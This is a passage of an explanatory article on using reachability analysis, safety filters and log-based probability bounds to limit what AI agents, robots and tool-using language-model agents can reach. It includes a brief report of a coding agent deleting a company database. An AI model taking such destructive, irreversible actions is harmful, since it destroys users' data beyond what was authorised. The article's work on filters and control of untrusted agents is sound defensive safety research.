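# Bounding which future states an AI agent can reach as a safety measure

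## What it means for an agent to be able to reach a state

Reachability analysis is a method of formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically instead of testing for them. The analyst models a system and works out every state it could enter within a given time. Engineers use the results to check that aircraft keep their distance or that a program never enters an error state. AI safety researchers have asked whether the same calculation could measure and limit what an AI agent can bring about. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings without a person choosing each step. Some propose proving that an agent cannot reach any state on a list of bad ones. Others propose penalising it for changing what it can reach or achieve, counting the options open to it, or capping the number of steps it may take.

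People who run coding agents already use an informal version of the idea. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's "blast radius" as the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before somebody has to authorise something new. Credentials, file permissions and network routes set that radius, and a warning in the prompt doesn't shrink it. In April 2026, Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* reported that a Cursor coding agent had wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

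### States, actions and policies

A state is a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, complete enough to predict what each action may lead to. It covers more than location. In a University of Toronto tutorial, Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) illustrate this with a Rubik's cube, where a state is an arrangement of the coloured faces and a move leads from one arrangement to another.

"Complete enough" is a demanding condition. Suppose a backup succeeds when the disk has room and fails when the disk is full. Then "the agent is in the production folder" leaves out too much to count as a state, and the modeller has to split it in two. Defining a state is harder still for agents built on language models. The natural state of such an agent is the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies, which grows without limit. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety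 Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, replace the transcript with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent can write files. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues more generally that language environments come with no fixed list of states, so somebody must construct one before the mathematics can be applied.

An action is anything the agent can do in a state, and a policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that chooses the agent's next action. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Most versions also include a reward, a number that scores what happens, but reachability does not need one. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a small grid. When it tries to go east from one square,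 it moves with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. If it tries twice, its chance of having moved rises to 0.84. So a claim about what the robot can do needs a horizon k, the number of steps ahead it covers.

### The k-step reachable set

The k-step reachable set contains all states that some choice of actions could lead to within k steps. A short recursion builds it. Write Reach(k) for the set at horizon k, starting from a state s:

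Reach(0) = {s}

Reach(k+1) = Reach(k), together with every state that some action, taken in some state of Reach(k), leads to with probability greater than zero.

The rule includes every possible outcome in the set, whether it is certain or has a one-in-a-million chance.

Some authors compute the states a system can occupy after exactly k steps, rather than within k steps. The exact set for a given number of steps need not contain the sets for fewer steps. For example, Kuwajerwala and Chen note that the set for one quarter turn of a Rubik's cube lies inside the set for three turns but not the set for two, because three turns can reproduce an arrangement made by one turn and two cannot. For safety, the cumulative version, which includes every state reachable within k steps, is usually the right one, because a disaster at step three matters even if the system is in a different state by step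 five. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an overview of reachability for continuously moving systems such as aircraft, calls the exact version a "set" and the cumulative version a "tube".

A thirteen-state model of a file server illustrates most of what follows. The agent starts in state S. From there it can move to a scratch folder, L, or to a production folder, R. From L it can produce any one of eight harmless file arrangements, L1 to L8. From R it can make a backup, which leads to R1, or delete the database, which leads to R2. Every action has exactly one result, the agent cannot undo any move, and it can wait in any state.

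| Horizon | New states | Size of the reachable set from S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | L, R | 3 |
| 2 | L1 to L8, R1, R2 | 13 |

After two steps, the set of reachable states stays at thirteen however long the agent runs. Because the agent here can always wait, the states it can reach within k steps are the same as those it can reach after exactly k steps.

A smaller set of reachable states is not necessarily safer. If the agent had started in L, it could have reached nine states, all of them harmless. From R it could have reached only three, but the database is deleted in one of them.

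The designer can also run the same calculation backwards, by declaring an unsafe set of states that the agent must not enter and finding which states could lead into it. If R2 is the only unsafe state, these are R2 and R at horizon 1, and R2, R and S at horizon 2. L is not included at any horizon, so in this model an agent that has entered the scratch folder cannot reach R2.

### Possible, probable and guaranteed

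The statement that an agent can reach a state has at least three meanings. It can mean that reaching the state is possible, so that some policy enters it under at least one combination of random outcomes and other parties' actions. It can mean that reaching the state is probable to a stated degree, so that some policy enters it within k steps with a probability of at least 0.9, for example. Or it can mean that reaching the state is guaranteed, so that some policy enters it under every such combination.

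Research on automated planning has long distinguished weak plans from strong ones. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2011) describe both in terms of a game in which a player picks the result of each action. A weak plan is one that can succeed, so it will succeed if the player is friendly. A strong plan will succeed even if the player is hostile.

In the thirteen-state example, all three meanings agree because no action has more than one result. An agent that moves to R and deletes will arrive in R2 every time. The meanings differ if we remove the delete action and make the backup action unreliable, so that 99 times in 100 it leads to R1, and once in 100 it destroys the database and leads to R2.

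With the dangerous action removed, R2 is still possible, and the reachable set from S still has all thirteen states. But the probability of reaching R2 is now at most 0.01, because the agent gets only one attempt and R1 leads nowhere else. No policy can guarantee reaching R2, because the backup may work.

The bound of 0.01 holds only if the agent gets one attempt. If it could rerun the backup from R1 with the same chance of misfire each time, the probability that it had destroyed the database would pass 50% after 69 runs and 99% after 459. Planning researchers call a policy that keeps retrying in this way strong cyclic. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) gives the usual definition, under which such a policy is guaranteed to reach its goal only if chance is assumed to be fair, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. A short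 horizon therefore limits the probability of reaching a state even when it leaves the set of possible states unchanged.

What an agent can reach may also depend on other parties. If the delete action is restored, but an administrator may lock the production folder once the agent has entered it, deletion is possible but the agent cannot guarantee it. Nobody can calculate the probability of deletion without first estimating how likely the administrator is to lock the folder. Where no such estimate is possible, the modeller may treat the other party as an opponent. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that a strategy against an adversarial environment has to allow for every outcome with a probability above zero, however low. Bansal and colleagues model two aircraft this way, with the second as the opponent. Their unsafe set contains the positions in which the aircraft are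 less than five miles apart, and the backward calculation finds every position from which the second aircraft could force such a conflict even if the first flies as well as possible.

Which meaning to use depends on the purpose. Ruling out a harm means asking whether the agent could possibly cause it, or at least how probable that is, since an agent that cannot guarantee a deletion may still cause one 99 times in 100. The guaranteed sense is usually better for measuring how much control an agent has, because a 1% chance of wrecking a database by accident gives the agent little control over it. Many safety analyses use the probabilistic sense and bound the worst-case reach probability, which is the highest probability, over all permitted policies, of entering the unsafe set within k steps.

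### All policies, or the agent's own

So far a state has counted as reachable if any choice of actions leads to it, even if the agent would never make that choice. This can look unfair. An agent that always goes to the scratch folder and writes the third arrangement visits only three states (S, L and L3), but the calculation counts all thirteen as reachable, including deletion.

Analysing the agent's own policy is feasible in some cases. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues did this for small neural networks in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018). Their running example is a network that has to keep a pendulum upright. They translated the network and its environment into one set of linear constraints, then used a solver to determine whether the combined system could enter an unwanted state. The method requires the trained weights, and the analysis must be repeated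 if the network is retrained.

Agents built on large language models fit those requirements badly. Baheri and Wei give two reasons for leaving the model out of the analysis: it is opaque to mathematical analysis, and its operators replace it within months, so an argument about one particular model is soon out of date. The set of all states that some policy could reach avoids both problems, because it includes every state that the current agent or its successor will visit. If that set contains no unsafe state, neither agent can reach one. This holds as long as the successor has the same actions available and the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it, so a successor with an extra tool needs a new calculation.

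The drawback is that the analysis gives the same result for a careful agent and a reckless one. The result can change when the actions themselves are restricted. In the original example, forbidding deletion shrinks the set of reachable states from thirteen to twelve, and forbidding entry to the production folder shrinks it to ten. Kuwajerwala and Chen give the example of a rule that keeps a car two feet from every wall, which excludes some actions and otherwise leaves the driver free. Most practical analyses consider all the policies that obey some enforceable rule.

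*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) takes an intermediate position, using a one-tenth-scale racing car. The software takes the action the car's controller has just chosen, computes where the car could end up over a short horizon, and switches to a simpler safety controller if any of those positions would touch an obstacle. The check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so it was used with both machine-learning and conventional path-following controllers.

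### Sets that are too large and sets that are too small

The exact set is easy to write out for thirteen states. For systems that move continuously, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) notes that exact computation is possible only in rare special cases. Large discrete systems pose other difficulties. Analysts therefore mostly work with approximations that they know to be either too large or too small.

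An over-approximation of the reachable states contains all of them and possibly others. If it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe, but finding an unsafe state in it doesn't prove the system unsafe, because that state may not be reachable. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) defends the method on the grounds that its only possible error is to classify a safe system as unsafe.

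Suppose an analyst of the file server saves effort by treating L and R as one state, "in a folder". This is an abstraction, a smaller model that treats many real states as one. In this model, an agent already in the scratch folder can reach twelve states instead of the true nine, and the deleted database is one of the three extra states. The analyst can remove this false alarm by splitting the merged state again.

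*Agents as Software* (2026) proposes over-approximating the states that an agent handling customer refunds might be in. A refund can be premature even when the order number and amount are both valid, so an analyser would flag any path on which the agent could pay before confirming that the order exists, the return has arrived and the policy allows the amount.

An under-approximation contains only reachable states, but may miss some. If it contains an unsafe state, some policy can reach that state, so the claim of safety is false. If it contains no unsafe states, the agent may still be able to reach one. Analysts often compute both an under-approximation and an over-approximation since, as *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) points out, the under-approximation also indicates how loose the over-approximation is.

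Ordinary testing under-approximates the set of reachable states. Every state that appears in a test run is reachable, but a state's absence from the tests is only weak evidence that it is unreachable. For example, a tester who runs the backup that misfires once in 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no deletion in 100 runs, each from a fresh start.

An over-approximation must include everything that can happen, and a proof about a model doesn't show whether the model left something out. Baheri and Wei ask the engineer to list the possible results of each tool call. Extra entries in that list only loosen their bound, but one missing entry breaks the guarantee. An engineer who has removed the delete action and doesn't know about the misfire would list R1 as the only result of a backup. The calculation would then return twelve states and a valid proof that the agent cannot reach R2, but one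 backup in a hundred would still destroy the database.

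## The case for proving that bad states cannot be reached

To rule out a harm, someone can define a set of unsafe states, such as those in which the database no longer exists, and try to prove that no permitted behaviour can reach them. If chance makes that impossible, they can instead try to prove that the probability of reaching them stays below some small limit under every permitted behaviour. Either result holds regardless of the agent's goals or past behaviour.

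Supporters of this approach usually compare it with testing, which Akintunde and colleagues argue gives statistical guarantees at most. Constrained reinforcement learning, a common training method, teaches an agent to earn reward while keeping its rule violations below a limit. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) object that this method also proves nothing about the resulting behaviour, and that most versions set the limit above zero anyway.

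Reachability is also a modest requirement. Engineers can write much richer ones, such as that every request eventually gets an answer, but checking those takes a lot of computation. Akintunde and colleagues think reachability is often the only property anyone can feasibly verify on a real system.

The approach needs an unsafe set that somebody can write down. One aviation benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) requires that two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A rule such as "Don't make a distressed child more upset" is much harder to turn into a set of states. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies these ideas to language models in settings such as autism therapy, but offers no absolute formal guarantee,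 partly because unsafe states are so hard to define there.

### Computing the worst-case reach probability

Write V_k(s) for the worst-case reach probability at horizon k, starting from state s. A short recursion computes it:

V_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

V_k(s) = 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise V_k(s) is the maximum, over permitted actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V_(k−1)(s′).

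Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to s′. An agent with k steps left takes one action, reaches a next state, and then has k−1 steps left. The sum averages over the possible next states, and the maximum selects the action most likely to lead to a bad state within the remaining steps. Because of the maximum, the result is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state under any policy, including ones nobody has thought of.

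In the thirteen-state example, R2 (the deleted database) is the only unsafe state, so V_0 is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. At horizon 1, the production folder R also scores 1 because the delete action leads from R to R2 with certainty. The start state S still scores 0 because one step takes the agent no further than L or R. At horizon 2, the agent can move from S to R, which scores 1 with one step left, so S scores 1. The scratch folder L scores 0 at every horizon.

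If the delete action is removed, no action leads to R2, so every other state scores 0 at every horizon and the proof is complete. If the backup misfires one time in 100, the scores change again. The table gives V_k(S) for four versions of the server.

| Horizon k | Delete allowed | Delete removed, backup reliable | Delete removed, backup misfires 1 in 100 | Same, and the agent can rerun the backup |
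|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the agent uses one step to enter the folder and has k−1 steps left for backups, so the score is 1 − 0.99^(k−1).

The recursion also shows which action gives each maximum, so the designer can see what to forbid. Forbidding an action can lower a score but never raise it, because the maximum then covers fewer choices. Giving the agent a new tool adds choices, so each score either rises or stays the same.

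### Searching forwards and backwards

The recursion traces danger backwards from R2 to R and then to S. A forward search instead begins at the start state, builds the k-step reachable set and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set. For an exact finite model, the two searches agree on whether the agent can reach an unsafe state, but they can require very different amounts of computation.

On the file server, the forward search from S visits all thirteen states, while the backward search from R2 visits only three. If the scratch folder could be arranged in 100,000 ways instead of eight, the backward search would still visit only three. Forward search does better when thousands of states could lead to disaster but the agent can reach only a few of them from where it starts.

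A backward search also covers every starting state at once, so software can store the result and consult it while the system runs. In *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020) chose backward search for a self-driving car partly for this reason. They also found planning with forward sets too cautious in traffic. The forward set of a neighbouring car contains everywhere that car could go, and a planner that avoids the whole set doesn't account for its own ability to react later.

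### Guarantees without a horizon

A k-step bound gives no information about step k+1. Suppose that one of the eight file arrangements, L8, contains a script that deletes the database, and that the server runs the script ten steps after the agent produces L8. The agent needs two steps to produce L8, so the script deletes the database at step 12, even though the agent no longer has the delete action. V_11(S) is 0, which is a correct proof of safety for eleven steps, but V_12(S) is 1.

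A longer horizon would catch this script but not one with a longer timer. For a finite model, a better test is whether V_k equals V_(k−1) in every state. If it does, further rounds of the recursion will return the same numbers, and the bound holds for all time. The original example passes this test at horizon 3. The test has to cover every state, not only the start, because in the version with the script, the score of S stays at 0 for eleven rounds while another state in the countdown changes from 0 to 1 in each round.

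Most guarantees without a horizon depend on an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system can always be kept inside. From each state in the set, at least one permitted action must keep the system in the set, whatever the outcome. If the system starts in the set and its controller always picks such an action, the system never leaves. In the original file server, the twelve states other than R2 form an invariant set, because the agent can always wait. This protects the database only if something makes the agent choose an action that stays in the set. The scratch folder's eight arrangements form a stronger kind of invariant set, since no action leads out of it.

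Finding the largest invariant set can be hard, so engineers often build a smaller one from a backup policy. The construction in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) starts with a small set of obviously safe states that the backup policy never leaves, such as those in which a robot is standing still. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, run from there for H steps, avoids failure and ends in that small set. One step of the backup policy from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, because the remaining path is the old path without its first step, plus one more step inside the small set. Checking H steps is therefore enough to guarantee that the backup policy will avoid failure indefinitely from a recoverable state.

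Thumm and colleagues use this argument to protect robots. At every time step, their software plans one step of what the agent wants to do, followed by a complete emergency stop. It then computes everywhere the robot and the obstacles could be during that manoeuvre. The robot takes the step only if these regions don't overlap. Otherwise, it carries out the last emergency stop that the software verified. Their agent was the first learning agent guaranteed to have zero violations on the OpenAI safety gym, a standard set of simulated tasks. They also ran the method on a robot arm working near people.

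However, the stopping place must actually be safe. A stationary robot arm usually is, but Wang and colleagues point out that a car that stops abruptly on a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

One can also prove invariance without computing a reachable set. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses inductive invariants to verify systems with neural-network controllers. The counterpart for systems that move continuously is a barrier certificate, a function whose value starts on one side of zero and can never cross it, while the unsafe states lie on the other side.

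### Other people and programs in the model

The recursion above includes only one decision-maker and random events. Real environments also contain people and other programs, and the bound depends heavily on how the modeller represents them.

Suppose the administrator from the earlier example gets one opportunity to lock the production folder between the agent's arrival and its next action, and the delete action is available again. If the modeller treats the administrator as chance and estimates that the folder gets locked nine times in ten, V_2(S) is 0.1. If the modeller instead treats the administrator as unrestricted nondeterminism, either response may happen and neither has a probability, so the recursion takes the worst response instead of the average, and the score is 1. If the modeller treats the administrator as the agent's opponent in a game, who locks the folder whenever that would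 stop a deletion, the score is 0.

All three numbers are correct for their models, but the score of 0 depends on how vigilant the administrator is assumed to be. Safety proofs therefore tend to model anyone whose behaviour the designer can't vouch for as nondeterministic, or as an opponent trying to bring about a bad state.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) gives a precise way to write down who is relying on whom. Older temporal logics can state that something holds on every possible path of events, or on at least one. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), added statements about the paths that can result from a game. The ability operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, call it a "cooperation modality". For the file server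 with an administrator:

- ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ eventually deleted is false, because the administrator can lock the folder.
- ⟨⟨administrator⟩⟩ never deleted is true, for the same reason.
- ⟨⟨agent, administrator⟩⟩ eventually deleted is true, because the two together can delete the database.
- ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩ never deleted is false. It would mean that the database survives whatever anyone does.

The last formula is the strongest safety claim of the four because the safety it describes doesn't depend on anyone's help. The second is weaker than it looks because it establishes only that the administrator has a winning strategy, and the administrator may fail to use it. Alur and colleagues showed that the time needed to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the size of the game and the length of the formula, but the game itself may be enormous.

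### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

These ideas have succeeded mostly in controlling vehicles and robots, whose motion can be modeled with physics. The standard method for systems that move continuously is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the kind of differential equation that engineers solve to apply it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give a version for discrete time steps, which is easier to follow.

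The engineer first chooses a function ℓ(s) that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety margin M(s) is the smallest value of ℓ that the system will ever have, now or later, if the controller does as well as it can:

M(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the maximum, over actions a, of M(f(s, a)),

where f(s, a) is the state that follows. If M(s) is negative, the system is doomed: it has failed already or will fail whatever the controller does. Doomed states can come well before visible failure. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm reaches for a green block between two red ones and knocks the red ones. They have fallen over by step 28, but the calculation identifies the situation as doomed at step 14, when they begin to tip.

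The doomed set is usually smaller than the set the worst-case recursion identifies, because the recursion uses the worst action at each step and M uses the best. On the original file server, S and R both score 1 in the recursion at horizon 2, because some policy starting from either state deletes the database. Neither state is doomed, because an agent in R can make a backup instead.

The method treats other actors as opponents. Wang and colleagues take the maximum over the robot car's actions and the minimum over everything the other driver might do. Their example is a car surrounded by other cars. It hasn't hit anything yet, but a collision is inevitable if every neighbour behaves as badly as possible, so a planner should avoid getting boxed in at all. The method gives essentially exact answers for complicated dynamics, up to the resolution of the grid on which the computer solves the equation.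 But it quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so Wang and colleagues have to treat the other cars one pair at a time.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a program that sits between an agent and its surroundings and overrides an action only when necessary. The agent proposes an action, and the filter predicts the next state. If the margin M in that state is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action that keeps the system safe. Like the racing car's safety check, the filter doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the agent can even be a human with a joystick.

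For an untrusted agent, this is probably the most useful result in the field. The doomed set determines which actions the filter blocks, and with those blocked, the worst-case recursion over the remaining actions returns 0. On the original file server, a filter would let the agent enter the production folder, make backups and wait, and would block only the deletion. If a backup misfires once in 100 times, however, a filter that guards against every possible outcome would have to block backups too.

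Overrides can be unpleasant even when they are safe, because a robot that brakes hard whenever safety is in doubt is tiring to work with. Thumm and colleagues tried penalising the agent each time the safety system stepped in. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with 0.1 the agent avoided interventions above all else and its performance fell sharply. They got better results by checking the agent's whole intended movement in advance and replacing it with a nearby safe one. Similarly, Wang and colleagues give a car's controller the list of safe actions and let it choose the one closest to its plan. Cano Córdoba extends filters of this kind, known as shields, to work when sensor readings arrive late.

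### Verifying neural-network controllers

A filter leaves the agent unexamined. The alternative is to prove that a particular trained controller is safe without a filter. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this task. In the first, the analyst checks a property of the network alone, for example that small changes to an image don't change the label the network gives it. In the second, called closed-loop, the analyst has to follow the network and its surroundings over many steps, because each output changes the surroundings, which change the next input.

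Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the closed-loop system's state space into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every action the network might choose anywhere inside it. They then compute which cells those actions could lead to, and repeat the process from those cells. The result is an over-approximation of the reachable states, which includes every state the system can reach and possibly some it can't.

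They demonstrated the method, using 341,523 cells, on a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The set of possible states shrank until only the hilltop remained, which proved that the network gets the car there from any starting position and speed. They also tried replacing the verification tool with 100 random samples per cell. The samples missed one of the 344,127 possible actions that an exhaustive tool found, and one missing action in one cell is enough to invalidate a proof. The exhaustive tool was also faster in this test, taking 73 seconds compared with 173 for sampling.

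Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 round of an annual competition for closed-loop tools. Four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted some or all of twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. Four of the benchmarks show the range of results:

| Benchmark | What the tools had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front slows suddenly | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
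| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | The drone settles within a narrow band of altitude within 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 3,466; JuliaReach could not |
| Airplane, 12 state variables | Sideways position and angles stay within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation, each within 7 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | Speed stays below a limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Neither tool that reported a result could prove it |

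The airplane result is a success for the method because it exposed a faulty controller and gave a specific starting point from which the controller fails. The spacecraft docking result is more discouraging. Simulated flights look stable, but CORA's over-approximation grows so fast that it soon includes unsafe speeds. JuliaReach produced a proof only with the range of starting speeds cut in half.

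Training can make a controller easier to verify. On a benchmark in which a robot drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

The aircraft benchmark shows how much safety can depend on another actor's choices. A network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within certain limits. The full requirement covers every possible choice, but the tools that reported results used fixed rules for the pilot's choices. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation for one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

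These systems are small, and no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons. The list of solved and unsolved problems barely changed from 2025. The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to handling larger systems.

### Filters that work from camera images

All the methods so far need someone to write down the state and how it changes. Nobody can do that for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues had the robot learn both using a world model. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. People label images in which a spill has happened, and a second network learns to recognise such failures from the latent state. A third network learns to approximate the margin M from futures that the world model predicts.

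The first test used a simulated car, where the correct answer was known. Of 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the controller that worked from images avoided it from 240, and one with access to the true state avoided it from 246. In the simulation with the blocks, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter, compared with 36% without it, and the robot completed its task more often. With a real arm and a bag of Skittles, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag.

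These are good results for robotics, but they are not proofs. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the failure classifier. When they trained a world model on data from a car that had never turned right, the filter treated states as unsafe if the only escape was a right turn. That error was on the cautious side, but not all errors are. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that mistakes in the world model carry over into the safety margin, and proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as it detects errors in its predictions.

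Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, trace one such error to earlier filters' use of the average predicted outcome to judge an action. These filters could rate an action as safe even when an unlucky outcome would be disastrous. Seo and Bajcsy add an opponent inside the world model, which picks the worst next state from a set of plausible ones. In one simulated task, a robot had to slide one block onto another with friction and weight it couldn't observe. One policy failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with the older kind, but in 19% with the opponent added. On a real arm serving a fried egg, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%. When the opponent wasn't restricted to plausible states, it generated impossible accidents, and the simulated robot never completed the task.

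Mootz and colleagues identify a limit that a better filter cannot remove. If the world model compresses a safe situation and an unsafe one into the same latent state, any filter that uses only the latent state must treat them alike and will be wrong about one. They can still bound the risk statistically. They set the filter's threshold with a held-out sample of unsafe actions, which keeps the probability of leaving the recoverable set in any single step below a chosen level, provided that the unsafe actions the robot encounters in use resemble those in the sample. Over a long run the risk can still add up, as it did with the unreliable backup.

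## A reachability bound for language-model agents that use tools

Software agents are easier to analyse than robots in one respect, because they log every tool call and its result. Baheri and Wei use these logs to bound the probability that an agent does something irreversible during a task, such as deleting a database. The bound holds for any language model that works behind their filter, and it can be computed without access to the model's weights.

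### From a transcript to a few facts

In Baheri and Wei's file-system example, four yes-or-no facts represent the transcript: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write files, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, so there are sixteen abstract states however long the transcript becomes.

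The actions are types of tool call, such as read, write and delete. If a call's harm depends on an argument, such as the file path, the engineer must split the action into several or add a fact to the state. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the task.

The filter lists the permitted calls for each abstract state, and HALT is on every list. The controller behind the filter may use the whole transcript, act at random or change its strategy halfway through, as long as every call it executes is on the list for the current state.

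The method rests on four assumptions:

- The abstract state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state, and nothing else in the transcript affects them.
- Harm is permanent, so the system never leaves an unsafe state.
- Halting is always possible and always safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever controller makes it.

The assumption about halting is reasonable for many office tasks, but a half-finished database migration would violate it. The bound depends most on the assumption about the abstract state. Baheri and Wei test this assumption on their logs and calculate how much a small violation would add to the risk.

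### Estimating probabilities from logs

If the engineer knew the probability of every result, the worst-case recursion would give the answer directly. Usually nobody knows these probabilities, so Baheri and Wei count how often each result followed each action in each state.

Standard confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, but the agent that produced the logs chose its actions partly in response to earlier results. If it stopped making backups after the first one that misfired, for example, the number of backups in the logs would depend on the outcomes the analyst is counting. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number n for each pair of state and action before looking at any data, and use only the first n results. If the logs contain fewer than n, they treat the probabilities for that pair as completely unknown.

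They then surround each estimate with a confidence set, which contains every set of probabilities that the logs leave plausible. Its radius is

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^m − 2) × N / δ ) ),

where m is the number of results the call could have, N is the number of state–action pairs with more than one possible result, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the confidence sets misses the truth. To measure how far a candidate is from the observed frequencies, one adds up the absolute differences across all the possible results. Moving a probability of x from one result to another changes that total by 2x, so the worst member of the set has up to β/2 more probability on the most dangerous result than the logs suggest.

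The file server with the unreliable backup and no delete action shows how this works. The backup is the only uncertain step and has two possible results, R1 and R2 (the deleted database), so m = 2 and N = 1. With δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Logged backups used | Misfires among them | Estimated risk per backup | Worst risk in the confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
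| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

An analyst who trusted the estimate from 100 clean backups would conclude that backups are perfectly safe. With a designer's risk budget of 0.05, a filter based on 1,000 logged backups would have to block further backups, while one based on 10,000 could allow them. More data makes the filter less restrictive, even though the server hasn't changed.

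If the logs contain no backups, the worst risk is 1, because the confidence set includes every possible split of probability between R1 and R2, even the one in which the backup always destroys the database. The bound includes this risk only because the engineer listed R2 as a possible result.

### The recursion and the theorem

Write C(s, a) for the confidence set of action a in state s. The robust version of the recursion takes a maximum over this set as well as over the permitted actions:

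V̄_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

V̄_k(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if the agent has halted. Otherwise, V̄_k(s) is the maximum, over permitted actions a and over probabilities q in C(s, a), of the sum over next states s′ of q(s′) × V̄_(k−1)(s′).

The inner maximum takes little computation. The program sorts the possible results by danger and moves probability from the safest to the most dangerous until it has moved β/2 in total.

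The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, the following holds for every state s, every horizon k up to the length of the task, and every controller π behind the filter:

V_k^π(s) ≤ V_k(s) ≤ V̄_k(s)

The left side is the probability that this particular controller enters an unsafe state within k steps. The middle term is the true worst-case reach probability under the filter, which is unknown. The right side is computed from the logs and the filter alone. If it is at most 0.10 at the start of the task, no controller behind the filter has more than a 10% chance of causing the harm. With δ = 0.05, there is up to a 5% chance that the logs were unrepresentative enough to make the bound wrong.

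The left-hand inequality lets one calculation cover every controller. At each step, a controller picks one permitted call or randomises among several, so its chance of eventual harm is an average over permitted calls, which can't exceed the maximum. How the controller reads the transcript may affect which call it picks but, by assumption, not what that call does. The same argument applies to the remaining steps. The right-hand inequality holds because the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, so the worst member of each set gives at least as high a chance of harm as the true probabilities do.

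The bound therefore remains valid when the operator changes only the language model. The designer can also use the same logs to choose a filter and then certify it, because the confidence sets depend only on the data. If the sets contain the truth, the bound is valid for every possible filter at once.

### Searching for a useful filter

A filter that permits only HALT always meets the risk budget, because its certified risk is zero, but it also prevents the agent from doing any work. The practical problem is to find a filter that meets the budget and forbids as little as possible.

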